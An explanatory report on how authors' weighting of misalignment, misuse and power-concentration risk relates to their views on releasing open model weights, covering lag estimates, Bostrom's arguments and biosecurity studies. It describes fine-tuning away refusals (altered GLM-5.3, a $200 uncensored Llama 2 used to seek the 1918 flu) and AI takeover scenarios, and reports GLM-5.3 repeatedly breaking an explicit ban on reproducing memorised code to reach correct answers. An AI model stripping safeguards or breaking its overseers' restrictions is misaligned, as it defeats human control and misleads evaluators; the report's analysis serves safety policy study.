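# How an author's division of AI risk bears on whether they support releasing model weights

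## Open weights, three kinds of AI risk, and what a risk split is

An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released powerful open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which practice is safer for the most capable models.

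They also disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some expect it to come from AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, some from people who use AI as a weapon, and some from a government or company that uses AI to dominate everyone else. The two disagreements are connected because publishing weights may increase one of these dangers and reduce another.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, discussed the connection in an overview that followed the US executive order on AI of October 2023. It argued that the effects of open models are hard to measure, so people tend to rely on whichever benefits or risks they already care about most. But it also found that people with the same priority disagree about release. Among those who put safety first, some oppose release because bad actors can remove a model's safety features, while others favour it because more people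 can then inspect a model and fix its faults.

### What a developer publishes

Weights are numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Someone who downloads the weights skips training, which is the expensive part, but still needs hardware that can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer decides who gets an account and what they may change, and so controls fine-tuning, which is further training on new data that alters how a model behaves. Some closed models have no outside users.

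Full open source requires more than releasing weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that the term traditionally covers code, data and methods, and that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and training code. Many releases that companies call "open" leave these out. Some companies still publish more than the weights. Moonshot's 2026 release of Kimi K3 also included a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The article does not list training data among the released materials.

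Some developers also publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, which open-source software licences generally do not. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The debate about safety therefore concentrates on the weights themselves, because licence terms do little to limit what people do once they have them.

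### Why release is different from access

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways open weights complicate safety work. The dispute over release is mainly about three of them.

Users can remove the safeguards. Companies that run closed models filter requests and answers, but a person who runs a private copy can leave the filters out. Safeguards that the developer trained into the model are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any such safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make removal burdensome. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that Anthropic researchers had recently altered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but still performed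 most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to publicise this result, but it is what one would expect from Casper and colleagues' conclusion.

Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, may be a sturdier safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced models' knowledge of some biological hazards, but that one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss failed.

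Nobody can centrally monitor how a model is used once its weights are released. A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy that runs on someone else's computer. Researchers can't observe this use either, so they have trouble establishing how far a model has spread or what harm it has done.

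A developer also cannot take back released weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading that model more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and their copies would remain even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

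Casper and colleagues argue that the same lack of central control also produces the benefits of open weights. Independent researchers can study models close to the frontier (the highest capability available at the time), and power over the technology spreads to more people. Readers who fear terrorists will see unmonitored use as a defect, but it may appeal to those who fear the company that would do the monitoring.

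### How far open models trail closed ones

The argument matters in practice because open models are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, compared the best open and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The score gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

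This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up even if it scores higher in only 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

Newer figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured the gap on a single day, 3 December 2026. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the date chosen. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

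The lag also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months for an earlier model in the series. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

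The headline numbers may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones, and that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them, which would inflate the gap on private tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a projection that chip export controls and stronger defences against copying could extend the Chinese lag to nine months.

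Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and nine months. If the pattern holds, a capability that first appears in a model behind a company's controls will be available in a model anyone can download within about a year.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

*Misalignment risk* is the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports a small, harmless instance. Testers at the security firm Irregular explicitly forbade the model to output code reproduced from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. In the catastrophic version, a far more capable system gets around human restrictions in the same way when much more is at stake. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control and people cannot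 regain it.

*Misuse risk* is the chance that people cause a catastrophe by using AI to do mass harm. For example, a terrorist group might make and spread a new pathogen with a model's help. The harmful aim comes from the users, and the model does what they want.

*Power-concentration risk* is the chance that a company, government or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. For example, a president who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an order. The phrase "concentration of power" can mislead because it also has a milder use. CSET, for instance, discusses the balance of power within the AI industry, where the worry is that a few firms will dominate a market. Someone can share that worry without thinking a permanent dictatorship is likely.

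The categories overlap. If a small group uses AI-controlled weapons to seize a country and keep it, that is misuse because of the means and a concentration of power because of the result. Two authors who agree on every probability can therefore appear to disagree about which danger is greater. Suppose both give 5 points to an armed seizure of this kind, 6 to all other misuse and 2 to all other concentration of power. An author who counts the seizure as misuse reports 11 for misuse and 2 for power, while one who counts it as concentration of power reports 6 and 7.

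The category an author puts this scenario in also matters to the question of releasing weights. Open weights help a group that downloads the model behind its weapons, but a group inside a ministry or an AI company, with access that nobody else has, may lose its advantage if the weights are public. A reader has to know where an author counted scenarios like this, and who the author imagines carrying them out, before drawing conclusions from the author's totals.

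### Reading a risk split

A *risk split* is how an author divides total AI risk among misalignment, misuse and concentrated power. Authors express it in different forms, which are easy to mistake for one another.

Some authors give each risk a separate probability out of all possible futures, such as 20% for takeover and 24% for misuse. These figures are directly comparable, but adding them may overstate the total if the author thinks both could happen in the same future.

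Others give conditional probabilities, where one figure applies only if something else has or has not happened. Suppose an author puts 20% on catastrophe from misaligned AI, and 30% on catastrophe from misuse if misaligned AI hasn't already caused one. Out of 100 equally likely futures, misaligned AI ruins 20, which leaves 80. Misuse ruins 30% of those 80, or 24. The author's split across all 100 futures is therefore 20 points for misalignment and 24 for misuse, for a total of 44 rather than 50.

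If *p* is the probability of catastrophe from misalignment and *q* is the probability of catastrophe from misuse given that misalignment has not already caused one, then misuse contributes (1 − *p*) × *q* to the total risk. Comparing the author's 30% for misuse directly with the 20% for misalignment makes the misuse risk look one and a half times as large, but the converted figure is 24%, which is only a fifth larger. If the author had given 22% instead of 30%, misuse would come to 17.6%, below misalignment. The unconverted figure is still useful as the author's estimate of how dangerous misuse would be in a world that had avoided catastrophe from misaligned AI.

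Many authors rank the dangers without giving numbers. In a remark that CSET quotes, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the short-term dangers of proprietary AI "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open models. He was comparing two dangers, but he estimated neither and left out misalignment. A ranking of this sort could fit a split of 51 to 49 or one of 95 to 5, which might well support different policies.

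The meaning of any of these forms also depends on what the author counts as a catastrophe and over what period. An estimate of the chance of human extinction this century and an estimate of the chance of a major attack in the next ten years do not together make a split, because they cover different outcomes and different periods.

### Stances, and what counts as a documented case

A *stance* is an author's position on release, and there are four.

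An author who is *opposed* wants developers to keep the weights of frontier models private. David Evan Harris, whom CSET also quotes, accepts that the open-source movement has an important role but argues that unsecured AI poses an enormous risk that nobody can currently contain. An author whose stance is *conditional* wants release to depend on testing. Özcan and colleagues, for example, think developers should open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. A *neutral* author doesn't campaign for or against release, perhaps because the effects seem to cancel out or because other policies seem more important. An author *in favour* thinks developers should publish the weights, or at least that governments should not stop them.

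CSET observes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more powerful ones later. An author's *capability threshold* is the level of model ability above which their view on release changes. Any description of an author's stance should therefore include its date, and the threshold if the author gives one, because support for releasing the models of 2023 is weak evidence of what someone thinks about releasing those of late 2026.

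An author counts as a *documented case* only if both the risk split and the stance appear in that author's own words. Many prominent people don't qualify. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the view of Hugging Face head Clem Delangue that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. This is a defence of openness, but it doesn't compare misuse with takeover or concentrated power, so on that evidence he has a documented stance but no documented split. Guessing that he must fear concentrated power most because he defends open models would assume that splits and stances go together, and cases collected that way could not show whether they do.

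## How a risk split becomes a verdict on release

To judge release from a risk split, an author also needs a view of how release affects each danger. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people had good reason to fear that one company would control human-level AI, and noted that many others feared its misuse if the code were public. If both groups are right, whether release is a good idea depends on how large each danger is and how much release would change it.

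### The calculation

One way to combine the two judgements is to multiply them for each kind of risk and add the results. The formula is an illustration built for this comparison, not a method taken from the authors under discussion:

change in total risk = p(misalignment) × e(misalignment) + p(misuse) × e(misuse) + p(concentration) × e(concentration)

Each *p* is the chance of a catastrophe of that kind if the developer keeps the weights private. Each *e*, the *effect of release*, is the proportional change in that chance if the developer publishes them. For example, if misuse risk is 6% and release raises it by 20%, it grows by 1.2 percentage points, to 7.2%. Release makes catastrophe more likely overall if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

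If one developer keeps its weights private, people can still use other open models, closed models through an API, and ordinary sources such as textbooks. An assessment of release should therefore count only the *marginal risk*, which is the risk that release adds to what these sources already pose. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, summarises a six-step procedure for assessing it. An analyst specifies the threat, works out how much risk exists without open models, and works out what defences exist without them. The analyst then looks for evidence of what release adds, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

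Three hypothetical authors each put total risk at 10%. They all think release would raise misuse risk by 20% and cut power-concentration risk by 10%, but they divide the total differently among the types of risk.

| Author | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Effect of release on misalignment | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 2% | none | +1.0 points |
| B | 2% | 2% | 6% | none | −0.2 points |
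| C | 8% | 1% | 1% | +5% | +0.5 points |
| C | 8% | 1% | 1% | −5% | −0.3 points |

For A, release adds 1.2 points of misuse risk and removes 0.2 points of concentration risk, so A opposes it. For B, it adds 0.4 and removes 0.6, so B supports it. They agree about everything release does and reach different verdicts only because they fear different risks.

B's verdict would change more easily than A's. B would oppose release if it raised misuse risk by more than 30%, or if it cut concentration risk by less than about 7%. A would support release only if it cut concentration risk by more than 60%. The invented effects also weigh somewhat against release, because they raise misuse risk by twice the percentage by which they lower concentration risk. Even an author who fears the two risks equally would therefore oppose release.

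C mostly fears misalignment, and for C the other two terms nearly cancel. Release adds 0.2 points of misuse risk and removes 0.1 points of concentration risk, which leaves +0.1. The verdict then depends on the effect on misalignment, *e*, and C breaks even when

8*e* + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so *e* = −0.1 / 8 = −0.0125, or −1.25%.

C should favour release if it lowers misalignment risk by more than 1.25%, from 8% to below 7.9%, and otherwise oppose it. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of an AI takeover that precisely, and people who study this disagree even about whether release raises or lowers it. A and B have more room for error, because release would have to halve misalignment risk to change A's mind and raise it by more than 10% to change B's. So authors who put a heavy weight on misuse or concentrated power give some indication of their stance on release, but those who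 put a heavy weight on misalignment give very little until they also explain how release would affect misalignment risk.

### How well anyone knows the effects

The 20% and 10% are assumptions, and real estimates are scarce. The closest are for misuse, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell to 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place.

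The experts judged the safeguards together, so that drop of about two-thirds doesn't measure the effect of closed weights alone. The safeguards also included protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* also did not expect risk to rise in proportion to ability. They considered a laboratory trial of how much language models help people with wet-lab work, and expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. After seeing the results of the actual trial, from mid-2025, most slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak.

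### Bostrom's two problems

No comparable survey exists for misalignment and concentrated power, and the case rests on argument, much of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked how openness would affect the long-term outcome of AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), and at the time he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly.

He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable, so his arguments need some adapting before they apply to weights. A group with the code still has to pay for training, while a group with the weights does not. But weights alone don't show anyone how to train the next model. His points about how many groups could run a system close to the frontier therefore probably apply even more strongly to weights than to code, and his points about who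 could build the next system probably apply less.

Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, which corresponds to misalignment risk. The *political problem* is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by AI use it for the common good, which covers both misuse and concentrated power. He gave no probabilities, so the paper contains no risk split.

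Bostrom first considered whether openness might bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Safety research is already fairly open, so further openness would mostly speed up other AI research and let safety fall behind. But superintelligent AI might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and if it arrived sooner, those disasters would have less time to happen first. Bostrom gave both points little weight because he expected a modest increase in openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of research.

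### A closer race

Bostrom gave much more weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front in the final stages of the race to superintelligence. He argued that this harms safety in two ways.

A close race between developers removes the option of pausing. Some safety measures may depend on the details of the finished system, so developers couldn't add them until the rest of the work is complete. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six more months to design, build and test. A developer with a long lead can accept that delay, but in a close race the delay would let someone less careful take the lead. Having more competitors makes this worse, because it is more likely that at least one will be willing to go ahead without safeguards, and agreement is harder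 to reach.

It also removes the option of accepting worse performance in return for safety. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slow version for a while and spend the time improving it or getting others to agree to restrictions, but a developer with a narrow lead would be overtaken.

His six months were hypothetical, but most recent estimates put open models three to nine months behind closed ones. If the gap stayed that size, a leading company that paused for six months might end the pause with a system about as good as one anyone could download. This is the main argument that release raises misalignment risk. It depends on the leader being willing to use its lead for safety, since a company that would never have paused would not lose any time for safety work when its rivals caught up.

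### Who gains power

The same closeness makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom noted that this was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. It is also why B treats release as reducing concentration risk.

Openness would also change which groups are likely to gain influence. When algorithms are public, computing power matters more. It is spread across many countries, can be bought, and is partly controllable by governments, whereas an algorithmic breakthrough could belong to a single company or a few individuals. Bostrom therefore expected openness to keep influence closer to its present distribution. That would appeal to anyone who prefers existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens to whichever laboratory happens to succeed, but less to someone whose main fear is an existing government.

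He then gave a case where this reverses. Suppose advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, one researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* ideas with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find all *k*.

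In a model that Bostrom considered too simple to be realistic, a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, and a team of ten has about 65%. If each must find three ideas independently, the team is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If open publication has already supplied two of the three, the team is only about 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. The model shows how openness favours small groups when ideas are the bottleneck. If there were also plenty of spare computing power, a small group that found the final idea could use it to take control of the future, and openness would have made that more likely.

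He couldn't tell whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is similarly uncertain about market power, a milder form of concentration. It says open weights are more likely to increase competition among companies that build applications, but the direction of their effect on competition among model developers is less certain. Both the sign and the size of B's −10% are therefore open to dispute.

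Bostrom also separated capture by a small group from what he called a *singleton*, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a global arrangement that reflects many people's wishes. Openness makes both capture and a singleton less likely, and he thought making a singleton less likely could be catastrophic. For example, if an organism that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap to engineer but remains prohibitively expensive to defend against, one of many independent actors will eventually release it, whether in war, through blackmail or by accident. A world able to coordinate might prevent that. In the formula's terms, spreading power reduces concentration risk but may increase misuse risk.

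### Whether many AIs would check one another

Some people hope that openness would help with misalignment too. If many developers have comparable systems, those that remain under control could contain one that escapes. An author who believed this would conclude that release reduces misalignment risk, and for C even a small reduction would be enough.

Bostrom found the argument that many AIs would balance each other "quite problematic". Having many AIs doesn't mean that any of them will serve human interests. Competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw, and openness makes a common template more likely because developers can reuse each other's code. Systems can interact in ways nobody expected, as simple trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Even if the AIs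 did balance each other for a time, one might make a technical breakthrough that ended the balance.

Bostrom pointed out that if several AIs were safer than one, a single developer might be better placed to build them, since it could keep their abilities evenly matched. For the hopeful argument to work, he said, different goals would have to be enough for safety even when the designs were the same, and different developers would have to give their AIs different goals. The AIs might then compete to serve people, as companies compete for customers. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without one, he thought, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a strong power.

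Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one can cause related failures in many places, and a fix works only where people choose to install it. This doesn't amount to a takeover, but it suggests that many copies of the same few models are a poor check on each other.

### Outside scrutiny and the overall verdict

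Bostrom saw more promise for safety in letting outside researchers examine an open system. They can also make it more powerful, so this helps only if their work advances safety more than capability. He thought it might, because developers get frequent, objective feedback about whether a system works but can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders may correct that bias, and may also care more about safety because they have less to gain from the product. For an unusually careful developer, openness could have the opposite effect by letting in people who care less about safety, though Bostrom noted that most groups will regard themselves as unusually careful.

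His conclusions were tentative. He thought a closer race would make the control problem harder and outside scrutiny would help with it, and he considered both effects important but didn't put a number on either. On the political problem, he thought a closer race was worse overall for someone who wants to minimise existential risk, even though it makes capture by a small group less likely.

He also thought developers could get some of the benefits without publishing code. They could share safety techniques, which he considered almost unambiguously good, and be open about their goals and plans. Krakovna suggested publishing the part of a program that defines what the AI is trying to achieve while withholding the part that makes it good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check the aims without being able to run the system. The formula leaves out these intermediate options because it compares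 only release and secrecy.

More recently, Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release worsens it compared with closed release. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a developer that benefits from that conclusion. A lack of evidence for harm also doesn't show that there is no effect, particularly for a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened. If C nevertheless accepts an effect of zero, C's total is +0.1 points, which is a very weak reason to oppose release.

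### Where the sum breaks down

The formula assumes that each catastrophe belongs to one category, so the two authors who classified an armed seizure of power differently would get different answers. If release raises misuse risk by 20% and cuts concentration risk by 10%, the author who assigns 11 points to misuse and 2 to concentration gets a net increase in risk of 2.0 points, while the author who assigns 6 and 7 gets an increase of 0.5. A better formula would give the seizure its own term, with an effect that depends on who is likely to attempt it. Loose wording causes the same problem. Elon Musk, in a remark that Bostrom quotes, called wide access "the best defense against the misuse of AI", but the danger he then described was a small group with overwhelming power.

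The risks also affect each other. In the earlier example of conditional probabilities, misalignment had a 20% chance and misuse, at 30% of the remaining futures, had a 24% chance. If release cuts misalignment risk by a tenth, to 18%, misuse can occur in 82 of every 100 futures instead of 80, and its probability rises to 24.6%. The total risk falls by 1.4 points rather than 2, even though release hasn't made misuse any easier.

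Another assumption is that all catastrophes are equally bad. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group. He argues that people who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless and may be vengeful or sadistic, while developers train AI systems to be kind and honest. He acknowledges that a successful AI takeover would suggest this training had failed, and that future systems may learn mostly from tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

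The disagreement can change a verdict. If C thinks release doesn't affect misalignment risk but considers a concentration-of-power catastrophe twice as bad as the others, the 0.1 points that release removes from concentration-of-power risk count double. They then cancel the 0.2 points of added misuse risk, so C is indifferent to release.

For some harms, analysts can replace probabilities with expected losses. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a case in which AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Analysts have no obvious way to express permanent dictatorship in the same units.

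An author's values also affect the verdict. Bostrom observed that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to welcome a close race, because it makes wide sharing of the benefits more likely. If the wealth at stake is enormous, having some share of it matters far more to each person than how large that share is.

Release also has benefits unrelated to catastrophe. Tse and colleagues mention cheaper development of new applications, models that work offline or keep sensitive data on the premises, and versions for languages that large companies neglect. Bostrom thought nearly any increase in openness was desirable in the near term for reasons of this kind. Two authors might both calculate that release adds a tenth of a point to total risk, yet disagree about release because one thinks the benefits justify the added chance of catastrophe and the other thinks no ordinary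 benefit could. The formula gives only the change in risk, not how much added risk an author would accept for the benefits.

The effect of one release may be very different from the effect of a general policy. One more release changes little if a rival has already published an equally capable model, but small increases in risk accumulate. If each release raises misuse risk by 2%, then for A, who puts that risk at 6%, the first adds only 0.12 percentage points, but ten releases raise it by about 22%, or 1.3 points. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog in slowly heated water and recommends fixing a tolerable level of total risk before judging each addition. The effect on the speed of research may also differ. Bostrom thought one laboratory's decision to be more open would probably accelerate research somewhat, while a rule that applied to everyone might slow it down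 by reducing the profit from new ideas.

Bostrom considered developers that are open while the risks are low and become secretive as AI approaches the dangerous stage. They would get the early benefits of openness and avoid its later risks. But as he noted, openness that a developer can end at will is not a credible promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness. The same problem applies to weights, because a company that has released every model so far can still keep the next one private. Release can prevent a lasting concentration of power only if companies keep releasing models when those models would be most useful for mass harm.

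## Why a heavy weight on misuse counts against release

The hypothetical author A opposed release because A considered misuse the largest danger and assumed that publishing the weights would make it a fifth more likely. The case for expecting any increase is that after a developer publishes a capable model, someone removes the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and more people are then able to attempt serious harm. Nobody can withdraw the model if that harm comes to light.

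Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Some engineers think developers can build models whose dangerous abilities stay inaccessible even after someone removes the refusals. In a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked for evidence that these models add to the harm people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks few people would want to cause such harm. He says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don’t want to do terrorism", although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that a large number might.

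Hardly anyone disputes that release is permanent. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that restricting access to models cannot keep a dangerous ability from bad actors for long.

All four steps have already happened with AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to have no safeguards. He also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that people who make these images prefer open models because they run on the user's own device, where nobody moderates them.

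That crime requires little more than a model and a computer, but a biological attack requires much more. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information from a model is "one small step" on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

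### Esvelt's case against release

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, was the senior researcher on an early test of this argument. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people, including some with no biology training and some graduate students in synthetic biology. Each spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus while openly posing as a bioterrorist. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains, so it would probably fail to spread.

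Participants questioned Llama 2, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, and a version of it that outside developers had trained not to refuse requests. Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, so it could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. The altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, but one came close. Altering the model cost about $200, while training the original cost Meta an estimated $5 million.

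The experiment is good evidence that removing refusals was cheap. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because it included no laboratory work and no comparison group with only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already online. They argued that a model spares people the work of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy.

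They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the capability threshold at which unrestricted release does more harm than good, but that future models would. They proposed that a developer that published a frontier model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set size that the model helped to cause, whoever carried it out. Developers would have to buy insurance against this liability. A model with no ability in biology would be cheap to insure, and the premium would rise with its capabilities. A developer could still publish a dangerous model, but it would bear a cost that now falls on the public.

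Esvelt has since argued that the industry should withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users, as Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. A company can restrict access this way only while it keeps the model's weights closed.

Esvelt's stance is known, but he doesn't qualify as a documented case because the 2023 paper does not compare misuse with AI takeover or concentrated power. Other biosecurity writers are hard to classify for the same reason. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a US policy framework for open-weight models, says the consequences its authors are "most concerned about are biosecurity ones". That ranks only the dangers of open weights, and they might still consider takeover the greatest danger from AI as a whole.

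Guerra also works on misuse but takes a milder position. Her team tested several open models, found their abilities comparable to those of frontier models, and could remove their safeguards cheaply. She still calls open models a central part of the AI ecosystem and wants "managed access and not blanket prohibitions" for dangerous biological tools and data. People who work in biosecurity will write mostly about misuse, whatever they think of the other risks, so their career is weak evidence of how they divide AI risk.

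### Whether a safeguard can survive release

If developers could make dangerous abilities hard to recover, an author who feared misuse would have much less reason to oppose release. Training a model to refuse doesn't do this, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Researchers have had more success keeping the model from learning it in the first place.

The best-known result comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a primer for policymakers, the researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and kept their general abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, they scored well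 below unfiltered models. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Casper, who worked on the study, says the improvement over earlier safeguards is about tenfold. He says safeguards added after the initial training usually fail within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at best. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay from 2026, says the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, which would be more than a tenfold gain.

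Filtering has limits even when it works. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole scientific domain gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic or trying to filter out a tendency such as toxicity. They don't know whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The filter that protected the biology models also discarded many harmless documents.

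The 2026 essay converts resistance into money, and the result is discouraging. It estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. A safeguard also stops mattering once undoing it costs more than training an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost keeps falling. The essay assumes it falls by a factor of 1.4 a year if only hardware improves, and by a factor of 4.2 if algorithms improve as well. Suppose a developer wants an attacker to face a cost of at least $10,000 for the next three years. The cost today would have to be

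10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 with better hardware alone, or

10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000 with better algorithms too.

Those figures are about 140 and 3,700 times the $200 estimate. The comparison is rough because the tested models were small, and the essay's author knew of no published measurements of how resistance changes with size. Larger models might be harder to retrain, or easier because they learn from fewer examples. Still, the estimates suggest that even a much better safeguard would only delay misuse, and a group that can pay for a laboratory may not care about $10,000.

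Few developers check how well their safeguards hold up. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed standards for evaluating open models, and most met none. For now, an author worried about misuse has good reason to assume that someone can recover whatever a model learned in training.

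### How much a model helps a novice

It is harder to tell whether an unrestricted model would make an attacker much more likely to succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of comparison that Esvelt's experiment lacked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

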